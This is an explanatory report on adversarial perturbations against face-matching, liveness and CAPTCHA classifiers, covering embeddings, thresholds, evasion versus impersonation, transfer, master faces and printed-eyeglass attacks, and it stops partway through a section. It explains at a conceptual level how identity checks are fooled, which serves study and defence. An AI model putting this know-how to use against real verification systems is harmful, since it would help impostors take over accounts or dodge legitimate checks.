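# Adversarial attacks on biometric checks and CAPTCHAs: how classifiers are evaded or induced to err, and what defends them

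## What do human-verification systems decide, and how can a small change mislead them?

Human verification is any automated check that a user is a person, is physically present, or is a particular person. Websites use it to keep out programs that register accounts or copy pages in bulk, and phones, banks and border agencies use it to confirm identity. Most of these checks now depend on a classifier, a program trained on examples to sort inputs into categories such as "live face" or "printed photograph", or "same speaker" or "different speaker".

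A person can often make a classifier err by deliberately altering an input so slightly that people still read it correctly. Researchers call such an alteration an adversarial perturbation. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the subject, now associated with neural networks, to work from 2004 on spam filters. A few well-chosen changes to an email could defeat those filters without making the message hard to read. Even earlier, a group led by Tsutomu Matsumoto misled fingerprint readers with fake fingerprints made of plastic-like material.

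### Person, presence and identity

A CAPTCHA separates people from programs by presenting a puzzle and admitting whoever solves it, without identifying them. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the premise as economic, in that the task should cost a person little and software a lot, so that working at machine speed becomes expensive.

Spoof detection checks that a sample comes from a live, genuine person. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose vocabulary much of the industry uses, gives the general term as presentation attack detection. Liveness detection is the part that measures anatomy or reactions, voluntary or involuntary, to establish that a living subject is present when the sensor takes the sample.

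Biometric matching compares a sample with a stored record to decide whether both come from the same person. Verification is a one-to-one comparison against the identity the user claims, while identification is a one-to-many search through a database. Logging in to an account normally involves verification, which is the case this report covers from here on unless otherwise noted.

The three checks can disagree about the same visitor, and each can be right.

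| At the camera or website | Person, not program? | Live person at the sensor? | Face matches the account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account holder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A stranger | Yes | Yes | No |
| A stranger holding up the account holder's photograph | Yes | No | Yes |
| A program supplying a stored video of the account holder | No | No | Yes |

A perfect face matcher would still accept the photograph, because the face in it belongs to the account holder. In *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis* (Communications of the ACM), Cornell computer scientist Ari Juels makes the same point about fingerprint scans, which are not guaranteed to be legitimate just because they reach a server during a remote login.

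### One face check, from camera to verdict

When a customer opens a banking app and looks at the phone, the camera produces an image, which to a computer is a grid of numbers. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) describes the next steps. A detector finds the face and draws a box around it. An alignment step locates the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw, then rotates and scales the face into a standard position. Further processing may compensate for pose, lighting or a partly covered face. Alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a face-matching network from Google, from 98.87% to 99.63% on a standard test set of photographs.

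A neural network then converts the prepared image into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the face. The network is trained so that photographs of the same person give similar embeddings and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. The system compares the new embedding with the one it stored when the customer enrolled. A common measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

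Real embeddings usually hold hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a customer's enrolled embedding is (0.6, 0.8). A new photograph of the customer gives (0.8, 0.6), and the similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A stranger's photograph gives (1.0, 0.0), for a similarity of 0.60. All three vectors have length 1, so no division is necessary. If the system declares a match above a threshold of 0.70, it accepts the customer and rejects the stranger.

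By this point the system has reduced the image to a single score, and its decision depends only on whether that score is above or below 0.70. Changing the decision requires moving the score across that threshold, which can leave the face looking much the same.

### Two error rates and one threshold

Two photographs of one person never give identical embeddings, because light, angle, age and camera vary. Some genuine users therefore get low similarity scores and some strangers get high ones. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects.

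In an example with ten comparisons of each kind, the genuine pairs score 0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.77, 0.74, 0.72, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.47. The pairs of strangers score 0.61, 0.52, 0.44, 0.39, 0.33, 0.28, 0.22, 0.17, 0.11 and 0.05. Which pairs the system accepts depends on where the operator sets the threshold.

| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
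| 0.50 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 0.60 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 0.70 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

At a threshold of 0.55, both rates are 10%. Engineers call this point the equal error rate and often use it to compare systems. A better network separates the two groups of scores more widely, which lowers both rates, whereas moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other.

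Operators usually favour a low false match rate, because a rejected customer can try again or use a password. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better for every demographic group and recommend a false non-match rate below 5%. They also require one fixed threshold for everyone, so it must be strict enough for the group whose members the system confuses most often. Current face matchers do far better than these limits in NIST's tests. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, an algorithm ranked a little above the middle of more than 350 wrongly rejected about one genuine user in 93 (a false non-match rate of 0.0108) at a false match rate of one in a million.

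These figures describe strangers who make no attempt to deceive. NIST's *False Match Rate (FMR)* defines the rate using "zero-effort impostor" attempts, in which one person's ordinary sample is compared with another person's record. A rate of one in a million therefore does not limit how often someone could succeed with a prepared sample. NIST gives this as a reason for allowing biometrics only alongside a physical authenticator, such as a registered phone or security key.

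### What counts as an adversarial perturbation

Write the original input as x, a list of numbers such as pixel values, and the change as d. The altered input is

x' = x + d, with the size of d at most ε,

where ε is a small limit fixed in advance. The perturbation succeeds if the classifier gives a wrong verdict on x' although its verdict on x was right. In face matching, that means the similarity score has crossed the threshold. The attacker may want the score to fall, so that the system misses a true match (evasion), or to rise, so that it declares a chosen false one (induction).

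One common measure of a change's size is the largest change to any single number in the input. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses this measure with a limit of 8/255, so no pixel value may move more than eight steps on a scale of 255. Another measure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which permits a large change in a few places if the rest are small. Researchers use both to approximate whether a person would still read the input correctly, and neither does so perfectly. Some attacks on face recognition, for example, use printed eyeglass frames, which anyone can see and few would find suspicious.

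Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right and for which no d within the limit succeeds, so any reported figure has to be read alongside its limit. Researchers can't try every d, so they run a set of strong attacks on the classifier and count the inputs it still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack may succeed on more inputs. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against increasing perturbation strength, because the classifier that is most accurate on clean inputs may lose accuracy fastest under attack.

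### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels gives a classifier 10,000 inputs between 0 and 1. If each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, an attacker can shift every pixel by 0.01, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. This is about two and a half steps on the 255-step brightness scale, too little for most people to notice. Each shift adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, so all 10,000 together raise it by 1.0.

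The effect of a 1.0 shift depends on how much the score normally varies. If pixel values were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the score would have a standard deviation of about 0.29 across ordinary images. A shift of 1.0 would be more than three times that, enough to push most inputs over a threshold.

The score moves this far because the pixel changes all push it in the same direction. If a coin toss decided whether each pixel went up or down, most of the contributions would cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.01, a hundred times less. This is why a classifier can cope well with grainy or badly lit photographs and still fail on a deliberate change no larger than the grain. Input size also matters, because the effect of a coordinated shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the effect of random noise grows only with the square root of that number.

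*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave in this linear way, and that the same property explains why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. The arithmetic holds for any linear score, but later tests suggest that it does not fully explain the vulnerability of deep networks. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and act exactly linearly within each one. If the linear account were complete, an image and its perturbed version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found many region boundaries between the two, and more of them in the adversarial direction than in random directions.

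One competing explanation is that networks rely on patterns that predict the right answer in ordinary data but that people cannot see and an attacker can easily reverse. Another is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and disturbing one disturbs others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents evidence that superposition is at least one cause. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) keeps part of the linear explanation, arguing that linearity makes the attacks easy to compute and that the overlap between features determines which directions are sensitive.

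Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. For each category in a standard image classifier, they measured how many independent directions the set of confidently accepted images extends in. They found about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with 10 to 20 for natural images of the same category. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any point, so a picture of a dog almost always has a nearby image that the network classifies as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with smaller accepted sets resisted perturbation better, though even the most robust were far from human perception. The study tested networks that classify everyday objects, not face matchers.

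### What the attacker knows

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, including its structure and weights, and can calculate which direction of change to the input moves the score fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the answers. In a grey-box attack, which falls between the two, the attacker may know the type of network, for example, but not its weights.

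Few attackers on a live service would have white-box access, but researchers assume it to test the worst case. A defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge, including knowledge of the defence itself, should survive weaker ones. Surviving weak attacks doesn't show that a defence will survive stronger ones, and the taxonomy describes a history of published defences that looked strong against weak attacks and then failed against better ones.

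A black-box attacker learns much more from a system that returns its similarity score, which shows whether each attempt came closer, than from one that returns only "accepted" or "rejected", though published methods work in that setting too. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against image classifiers. NIST's identity guidelines call for disabling biometric login after 50 consecutive failures, or 100 if the system also has spoof detection. The comparison is rough because the two numbers come from different kinds of system, but it shows why a system should limit attempts.

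Such a cap does not prevent transfer, in which a perturbation made against one model also works on another. An attacker can build a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to find a perturbation, and present the result to the real system in a single attempt. Transfer is usually thought to work because separately trained models tend to draw similar boundaries between categories. It does not always work, and its success rate against face and voice systems has to be measured. Biggio and Roli add that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker knows something about the target. Anyone facing a face matcher knows that it takes images of faces and learned from them. Keeping a model secret makes attacks harder but does not rule them out.

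### Through the sensor or behind it

An altered sample can reach a biometric system by two routes. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the sensor something false or altered, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a recording played to the microphone. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the sensor and feeds data directly into the system, such as an image that its camera never took. Injection is easy to confuse with induction, which refers to the verdict the attacker wants rather than how the data arrives.

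Kilany and Mahfouz list spoofing, adversarial perturbation and digital manipulation as the three types of attack on face verification. That list mixes how an attack reaches the system with what it contains, since a perturbation can be shown to a camera or injected as data. The route affects how well the perturbation survives. Distance, angle, lighting and the limits of the lens change anything that passes through a camera, and can erase a pattern that depends on tiny, exact differences. Injected data keeps its exact values, so a high success rate on digital image files is stronger evidence about injection than about a person standing in front of a camera.

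Attacks on real services are often much cruder than those in the research literature. A face-recognition service used by US state workforce agencies found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, according to Vassilev and colleagues. People wore masks, submitted deepfakes, or used images or videos of someone else.

Defenders need a different protection for each route. Spoof detection examines the sample for signs that it is a copy, and NIST requires it for face recognition. To guard against injection, the verifier can check that the data came from a known sensor on a device that nobody has tampered with. NIST recommends this check, which can use a signed statement from the device. *Biometric data injection attack detection*, a European specification, covers test plans for injection but not the testing of presentation attacks. In 2026 the Kantara Initiative,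 which certifies identity services against NIST's guidelines, released criteria for the latest revision, whose new requirements include injection detection, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

### CAPTCHAs and the change of sides

The first web CAPTCHA appeared in 1997, when the search engine AltaVista made visitors read distorted letters to stop programs from adding spam links to its index. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University coined the name a few years later, for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Their early scheme, Gimpy, showed several warped, overlapping words. It was slow for users, and Yahoo adopted a one-word version. In reCAPTCHA, which followed in 2008, users typed one word that the system knew and one that scanning software had failed to read in an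 old book. By 2014 machines could outperform people on distorted text. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation*, cite a Google experiment in which people solved 33% of the most distorted puzzles and a machine solved 99.8%. Google later moved to a checkbox backed by picture grids, and then to scoring a visitor's behaviour with no puzzle at all. Meanwhile, paid workers had been solving puzzles for clients who wanted to get past them. Apple introduced tokens that let people pass the check by using a trusted device, and in June 2026 Cloudflare was developing a protocol with browser makers to manage bot traffic without CAPTCHAs, according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026). Puzzles can still sometimes stop strong AI systems. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling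 with CAPTCHAs?*, relays an incident from an Anthropic security report in which an advanced Claude model kept rechecking the same shapes for the odd one out until the challenge expired.

Heavier distortion no longer worked for CAPTCHAs because it defeated people sooner than machines. Designers could instead use adversarial perturbations, which mislead classifiers far more than they mislead people. A CAPTCHA altered this way is called a perturbed CAPTCHA. The site alters the input to mislead the bot's classifier, whereas in an attack on a biometric check, the person being checked alters the input to mislead the site's classifier.

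A classifier's error is therefore a failure in a biometric check but a success in a CAPTCHA, where it stops a bot. A CAPTCHA designer also doesn't need to hide the perturbation and can make it as visible as users will tolerate. Xu and colleagues regard this as an advantage because larger changes are harder for a solver to remove. But the designer seldom knows which model the bot runs, and so has to rely on transfer, where a perturbation made to fool one model also fools another. Research on making classifiers harder to fool protects face matchers but also helps people who build bots.

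## What separates an evasion attack from an induction attack?

An evasion attack stops a system from giving a correct result, while an induction attack makes it give a false result that the attacker has chosen. In a face or voice matcher, evasion lowers the attacker's similarity to their own record until it falls below the match threshold, and induction raises their similarity to someone else's record until it passes the threshold.

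### Two scores and one threshold

Write s for the similarity between a sample and a record, and t for the threshold, so that the system declares a match when s is at least t. Let x be the attacker's ordinary sample, x' the altered one, A the attacker's own record and V the victim's. The two attacks are then:

Evasion: s(x, A) ≥ t, but s(x', A) < t.

Induction: s(x, V) < t, but s(x', V) ≥ t.

An evasion attack makes the system reject a true match, which raises the false non-match rate, while an induction attack makes it accept a false match, which raises the false match rate. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (2023) measures induction by the share of altered faces that reach the match threshold against the target's photograph, and evasion by the share that fall below it against the original photograph.

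The condition on x rules out errors that the attacker did not cause. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (Nazari, Branco and Jourdan, 2023) omits this condition. It defines one face image as impersonating another whenever the distance between their embeddings is within the threshold, and as dodging it otherwise. Ordinary photographs of two strangers therefore count as dodging each other, even without an attack.

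Ordinary error rates describe people who make no attempt to deceive, so testers need separate rates for attacks. The international standard for testing spoof detection, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), calls someone who attempts induction a biometric impostor and someone who attempts evasion a biometric concealer. For one-to-one checks, it defines the share of impostors' attempts that end in acceptance and the share of concealers' attempts that end in rejection. Both rates cover the whole system, including spoof detection, so if a login system detects a concealer's mask and rejects the attempt, that still counts toward the concealer rate, because the concealer wanted to be rejected.

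### Competing names

"Induction" is not a standard term. Most researchers write "impersonation" or "targeted attack", which are better terms for searching the literature. "Induction" is useful because the false verdict an attacker chooses can be "live" or "human" as well as a person's name.

"Evasion" is a standard term with more than one meaning. Vassilev and colleagues apply it to any alteration of an input that makes a deployed model misclassify, whether or not the attacker chooses the wrong answer. They distinguish it from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. In their taxonomy, an induction attack on a face matcher is a kind of evasion. Other NIST researchers use the word more narrowly. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) reserve "evasion" for people who try not to be recognised and treat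 "impersonation" as its opposite. NIST's plain-language account of that work describes evasion as "trying to avoid looking like oneself".

| Source | Avoiding a true match | Causing a chosen false match |
|---|---|---|
| Nazari and colleagues | Dodging, non-targeted attack, de-identification | Impersonation, targeted attack |
| Kilany and Mahfouz | Obfuscation | Impersonation |
| Ngan and colleagues | Evasion | Impersonation |
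| ISO/IEC | Concealer attack | Impostor attack |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Untargeted evasion | Targeted evasion |
| Biggio and Roli | Error-generic evasion | Error-specific evasion |

The term "targeted" is also ambiguous. Biggio and Roli use it for an attack on particular samples or users, and they call an attack that aims at a particular wrong answer "error-specific". Suppose a man alters his face so that a watchlist system misses him. Biggio and Roli would call his attack targeted because it concerns one person's samples, but most face-recognition researchers would call it untargeted because he does not mind what the system answers as long as it does not name him.

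"Untargeted" and "dodging" also differ slightly. *FACESEC* (2021), a framework for testing face recognition, treats them as synonyms and describes the aim as getting a face misidentified as any other face. That fits a closed-set system, which always picks a name from a fixed list. An open-set system compares embeddings and can return no match, so a person can evade it without being given a wrong name.

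### Two records 80 degrees apart

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two embeddings, so a similarity threshold sets a maximum angle. A system with a threshold of 0.5 accepts any sample within 60 degrees of a record.

In a simplified example on a flat plane, the attacker's record is at 0 degrees and the victim's is at 80 degrees. The two records have a similarity of 0.17, so the system normally tells these people apart easily. It accepts a sample as the attacker's if it falls between −60 and 60 degrees, and as the victim's if it falls between 20 and 140 degrees.

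| Position of the sample | Similarity to attacker's record | Similarity to victim's record | The system matches it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (unaltered) | 1.00 | 0.17 | The attacker |
| 50° | 0.64 | 0.87 | Both |
| 70° | 0.34 | 0.98 | The victim |
| −70° | 0.34 | −0.87 | Neither |

The sample at 50 degrees is only an induction attack, the one at −70 degrees is only an evasion attack, and the one at 70 degrees is both.

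A region that matches both people exists whenever their records are less than twice the threshold angle apart, which here means less than 120 degrees. Such overlaps are normal because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so two strangers' records tend to be around 90 degrees apart. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) used a threshold of 0.448, or about 63 degrees, at which the matching regions of any two records less than about 127 degrees apart would overlap.

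Raising the threshold makes induction harder and evasion easier, and lowering it does the opposite. If the operator raises it to 0.7, the system accepts only samples within about 46 degrees of a record. An attacker starting at 0 degrees must now turn the embedding by 34 degrees instead of 20 to match the victim, but by only 46 instead of 60 to stop matching their own record. The sample at 50 degrees now matches only the victim. The 2023 edition of the ISO/IEC standard added a measure that sums the share of impostor attacks a system accepts and the share of genuine users it rejects, so a system cannot look secure by rejecting nearly everyone.

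### Why a face that impersonates one person may still match another

In *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) asked whether a face altered to pass as someone else also stops matching its owner. They ran seven published methods as impersonation attacks, using three face matchers and two photo collections. They made each altered face to fool one matcher, then tried it on all three.

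Between 48.5% and 99.8% of the altered faces stopped matching their owners on the matcher that the attacker had full access to. On the other two matchers, which stood in for a black-box target, the share never exceeded 18.2% and was often below 2%. In one typical set of results, 99.2% of the faces stopped matching their owners on the known matcher, compared with 2.2% and 18.2% on the unknown ones, where impersonation succeeded 25.6% of the time on average. Even if every face that stopped matching its owner on the unknown matchers had also passed as the victim, about three in five of the successful impersonations would still have matched the attacker.

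An impersonation attack pulls the sample towards the victim's record at 80 degrees. When the attacker can compute the embedding exactly, the sample gets most of the way there, and once it passes 60 degrees it also no longer matches the attacker. Another network responds to the same picture differently, so the sample may travel only part of the distance. If it reaches 50 degrees, it matches both the victim and the attacker. Zhou and colleagues give much the same explanation, that the boundaries of different models differ, so the altered face ends up just inside the victim's region without leaving the attacker's.

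They then designed an attack to pursue both aims. In the same test, it raised dodging on the unknown matchers from 2.2% to 5.4% and from 18.2% to 32.5%, while impersonation stayed at about 26%. An attacker can therefore gain on one aim without losing on the other, although the two compete. Most of the altered faces still matched their owners on the unknown matchers, so an investigator who has the attacker's photograph may be able to link them to a sample that fraudulently opened a victim's account. A match to two identities is less reliable as an automatic alarm, because Zhou and colleagues also found unaltered photographs that matched two identities.

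Their low dodging rates probably overstate how hard it is to avoid recognition in practice. To measure dodging, the study compares the altered photograph with its own original, so the attacker starts from a similarity of 1.0. A police or border database would hold a different photograph, taken on another day, and the attacker's unaltered face might score only 0.7 against it. Zhou and colleagues also set their threshold to accept one stranger in 1,000, ten times the rate that NIST's identity guidelines allow. Under a stricter threshold, dodging would succeed more often and impersonation less often.

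In ordinary image classification, an attack that induces a chosen wrong answer also evades the correct one. The classifier scores each category in a fixed list and outputs the one with the highest score, so to make it label a dog "cat", the attacker must raise the score for "cat" above the score for "dog". A face matcher instead compares the sample with each record separately, so it can match two people at once. A system that searches many records and reports only the best match behaves more like the classifier. For the sample at 50 degrees, it would return only the victim, whereas a system that lists every record above the threshold would return both people.

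The same gap affects people who alter their own photographs to stop face-recognition services from identifying them. *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) reports that earlier tools built around impersonation protected users only weakly when judged by dodging. A photograph at 50 degrees counts as a success for such a tool, yet a search for its owner would still find it. The paper also argues that impersonation invites abuse because it lets users choose whose identity they borrow.

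### Decisions with only two outcomes

A liveness check classifies its input as "live" or "spoof", and a bot detector classifies its input as "human" or "bot". When there are only two classes, an attack that evades one label also induces the other, so evasion and induction are the same.

When a classifier has only two labels, evading one means inducing the other. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) examines this case with malicious PDF files. The classifier computes a number g(x) from each file and labels the file legitimate if g(x) is below zero and malicious otherwise. The attacker alters a malicious file until g(x) becomes negative, at which point the file is labelled legitimate. Similarly, a printed photograph that avoids the label "spoof" is labelled "live".

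Biggio and colleagues add that a sample that only just crosses the decision threshold is unreliable for the attacker, since the defender can defeat it by shifting the threshold slightly. An attacker does better with a sample that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. If a liveness test records only whether an attack succeeded, the operator can't tell how far the threshold would have to move to stop it.

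The direction of the error still matters when there are two classes. A classifier can accept a fake as genuine or reject a genuine sample as fake, and an attacker could cause either. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) calls these false-negative and false-positive attacks, and uses "evasion" only for the false-negative kind. Its example is a network intrusion detector. An intruder who goes unnoticed is a false negative, while a flood of false alarms could make the system delete harmless data. The terms can mislead in biometrics because "positive" means an attack for a spoof detector but a match for a face matcher. A fake that gets past the spoof detector is therefore a false negative, while a stranger who gets past the matcher is a false positive.

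A one-to-one face check also has only two answers, so evasion and induction are the same attack against any single record. An impostor who avoids the answer "no match" against the victim's record has induced the answer "match". The two attacks differ in face recognition because two records are involved, and an attacker can avoid matching their own without matching the victim's. They also differ when a question has many possible answers. A CAPTCHA designer can accept any mistake by the bot or plant decoy answers to steer it towards a particular one.

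### Which systems face which attack

Phones and payment apps mainly need to resist induction, since a thief gains only if the system mistakes the thief for the owner. Ngan and colleagues give the example of fraudulent access to a bank account. Evasion is seldom a threat here, because people who don't want their own phone to recognise them can look away. ISO/IEC notes one exception, in which a person being forced to unlock a device may want the check to fail.

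A person on a watchlist, by contrast, benefits from not matching their own record. Ngan and colleagues give the example of someone trying to enter a casino unrecognised. *Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?* (Saha and Sim, 2022) sets a stricter condition for a police watchlist, called full evasion. The person must match nobody on the list, since a match to a different suspect would also lead to a stop. If the victim in the angle example were on the list, the sample at 70 degrees would fail this test and the one at −70 degrees would pass. People who evade a watchlist are not always criminals. Nazari and colleagues cite a lawyer whom a company allegedly kept out of its venues using face recognition because the lawyer's firm represented clients in litigation against it.

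Checks for duplicate enrolment also have to resist evasion. According to Kilany and Mahfouz, authorities use face verification to stop people from getting several driving licences or passports under different names. An applicant who already holds a document under another name needs the system to miss the earlier record.

The best threshold therefore depends on the use. A bank's high threshold would make evasion easier at an agency checking for duplicates. The agency can choose a lower one, but its staff will then have more false matches to examine.

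Some attackers need to cause both errors at once. Nazari and colleagues give the example of a wanted person who applies online for a licence in someone else's name. The application photograph has to match the other person but not the applicant's own police record. They therefore classify attacks by whether the altered face should match no one, one person or many, and by whether it should avoid matching no one, one person or many. A face made to match many people is known as a master face. Using FaceNet, with full knowledge of the network, they produced nine images that together matched between 57.27% and 58.5% of the people in a test database, compared with 43.82% for the best earlier method. An attacker can use such faces against a service with many accounts without choosing a particular victim.

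Saha and Sim describe a related case, a building whose face-recognition door admits anyone on file. An outsider gets in by matching any one of those people, which Saha and Sim call a break-in. This is a kind of induction because it produces a false match, but the attacker aims for the verdict "admit" rather than a particular name.

### Is induction always harder?

Researchers often assume that induction is harder than evasion. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) explains that an untargeted attack can aim for the nearest decision boundary, while a targeted one must reach a particular class that may be far away. *RobFR* (2020), a benchmark for face-recognition robustness, also describes impersonation (induction) as generally harder than dodging (evasion). An induction attack on a face matcher needs a picture of the victim, whereas evasion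 requires no one else's data.

Wang and colleagues' argument fits a classifier with many categories better than it fits a face matcher, because an untargeted attacker on the classifier can choose among many boundaries. In a face matcher, evasion means leaving the region around the attacker's record, and induction means entering the region around the victim's. Which boundary is closer depends on where the sample starts. A sample at 0 degrees, on the attacker's record, must turn 60 degrees to evade but only 20 to match the victim. A photograph taken in poor light might start at −45 degrees, with a similarity of 0.71 to the attacker's record, so that evasion takes only 15 degrees and induction takes 65. Evasion also has an advantage that a flat plane doesn't show, since it can use any direction away from the attacker's record, while induction must move towards the victim.

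Experimental results are similarly mixed. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) tested systems that use near-infrared cameras. In its digital black-box tests, dodging succeeded 65.45% of the time on average and impersonation 51.77%, compared with 37.61% and 19.30% for an older method that relied on transfer. However, those systems returned an identity and a probability, as an ordinary classifier does. Every successful impersonation was therefore also a successful dodge, which gave dodging some built-in advantage.

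Induction can evidently transfer better than evasion, contrary to the usual assumption. *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) took faces altered to fool one network and tested them on three others. With a standard attack, dodging succeeded on 40.40%, 44.23% and 31.27% of attempts, and impersonation on 37.97%, 70.47% and 42.57%. Impersonation did better on two of the three networks, as it did with the three other attack methods compared.

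Saha and Sim also found evasion harder, because the attacker's own face was in the database. Their small test used three attackers, a gallery of 40 faces and computer-generated changes such as beards and scars. Induction worked for all three attackers, who each passed as several people of their choice, but only when attacker and victim had similar attributes. Attempts on victims of a different sex or race failed. If people who look alike have records that lie closer together, an impostor has to change less to pass as someone similar, and an average success rate over random pairs of faces will understate the risk to someone whose impostor already resembles them.

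## How well do perturbations work against face and fingerprint matching?

Perturbations almost always succeed against a face matcher when the attacker knows its inner workings and can submit an altered image file directly. They succeed less often against an unfamiliar matcher, and even less often when the altered face also has to pass through a camera. Published success rates also depend heavily on the threshold each research team chose, and changing the threshold can change whether evasion or induction looks like the greater threat.

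### What the attacker optimises

To attack a matcher, an attacker searches for the change d that moves a similarity score s the most. As before, x is the attacker's image, and A and V are the attacker's and the victim's records.

Evasion: choose d to make s(x + d, A) as small as possible.

Induction: choose d to make s(x + d, V) as large as possible.

In both cases, the perturbation d has to stay within some limit. A white-box attacker can change all the pixels in the direction that helps the attack, either once or repeatedly. *AdvBiom* (Deb, Mistry and Parthe, 2023) illustrates this with ArcFace, a widely used face-matching network. After one round of changes, a photograph had a similarity score of 0.27 with its original, and after repeated rounds the score was 0.12. Both scores are below the illustration's threshold of 0.36, but the repeated changes are easier to see.

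Neither objective includes the threshold, so the search can continue after the score crosses it. The extra margin helps the attacker because a camera usually undoes part of the change. Each objective also involves only one of the two records, so a face altered to resemble a victim may still match the attacker.

Some early experiments used closed-set systems, which pick a name from a fixed list. To fool these systems, an evader lowers the probability of their own name, and an impostor raises the probability of the victim's.

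A change that someone wears needs a different kind of limit. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, write the altered image as

x' = (1 − M) · x + M · p,

where p is a printed pattern and M is a grid that holds 1 wherever the pattern covers the face and 0 everywhere else. Inside the covered area the pattern can be as strong as the attacker likes, since observers will see the object anyway. The limit applies to how much of the face it covers, and the attacker hopes that the object itself looks ordinary.

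### Why a result on image files may not survive a camera

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, first altered whole faces in image files, using full knowledge of the network. Every attempt at both evasion and impersonation succeeded, with an average change of 1.7 steps per pixel on the 255-step brightness scale. Printing a perturbation and scanning it back in changed each pixel by 22.9 steps on average, about 13 times as much, so printing would have destroyed such a subtle pattern.

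Printing, the camera and the light all affect how an adversarial pattern appears to a face matcher. The wearer also turns, smiles or speaks, and a sticker bends with the skin and never sits exactly where its designer intended. Researchers usually simulate many of these conditions and optimise the pattern's average score over all of them. The resulting pattern is weaker in any single condition than one made for that condition alone, but less likely to fail when conditions change.

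Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, tested how much some of these conditions weaken an attack. They made stickers for three volunteers with and without a correction for the colour errors of the printer and camera. The uncorrected stickers lowered the volunteers' similarity to their own records to 0.29, 0.38 and 0.19, and the corrected ones lowered it to 0.22, 0.32 and 0.16. The correction strengthened the attack for all three volunteers, but most of the drop in similarity occurred without it.

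Variation in how a face appears, such as a change of expression, tends to lower similarity scores, which helps an evader and hinders an impostor. One volunteer, wearing no sticker, scored 0.83 against their own record with a neutral expression and 0.66 with a sad one. In one impersonation attempt, the attacker's similarity to the victim was 0.36 with a happy expression and 0.22 with a sad one.

Few experiments have been done outside the laboratory. The 2024 survey by Wang and colleagues covers 40 papers on physical attacks against face recognition. In 26 of them, researchers photographed people under controlled conditions and fed the images to a matcher. Only four tested complete systems, such as a phone's face unlock, in uncontrolled surroundings. The survey also notes that researchers tend to attack older, well-known networks, so their results lag behind the systems in use.

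### Three people in printed eyeglasses

Sharif and colleagues responded to the printing problem by confining the pattern to a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6% of the face image. This let them use strong colours without making the wearer look disguised. Three of the four researchers wore the frames themselves, and the attacks used full knowledge of two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Both had been trained to recognise the wearers, because a test of evasion requires a system that would otherwise identify them. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room with no outside windows, and kept a neutral expression while moving their heads slightly.

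Each success rate below is the share of photographs from one session in which the attack succeeded. The last column counts an impersonation only if the network's confidence also exceeded a threshold.

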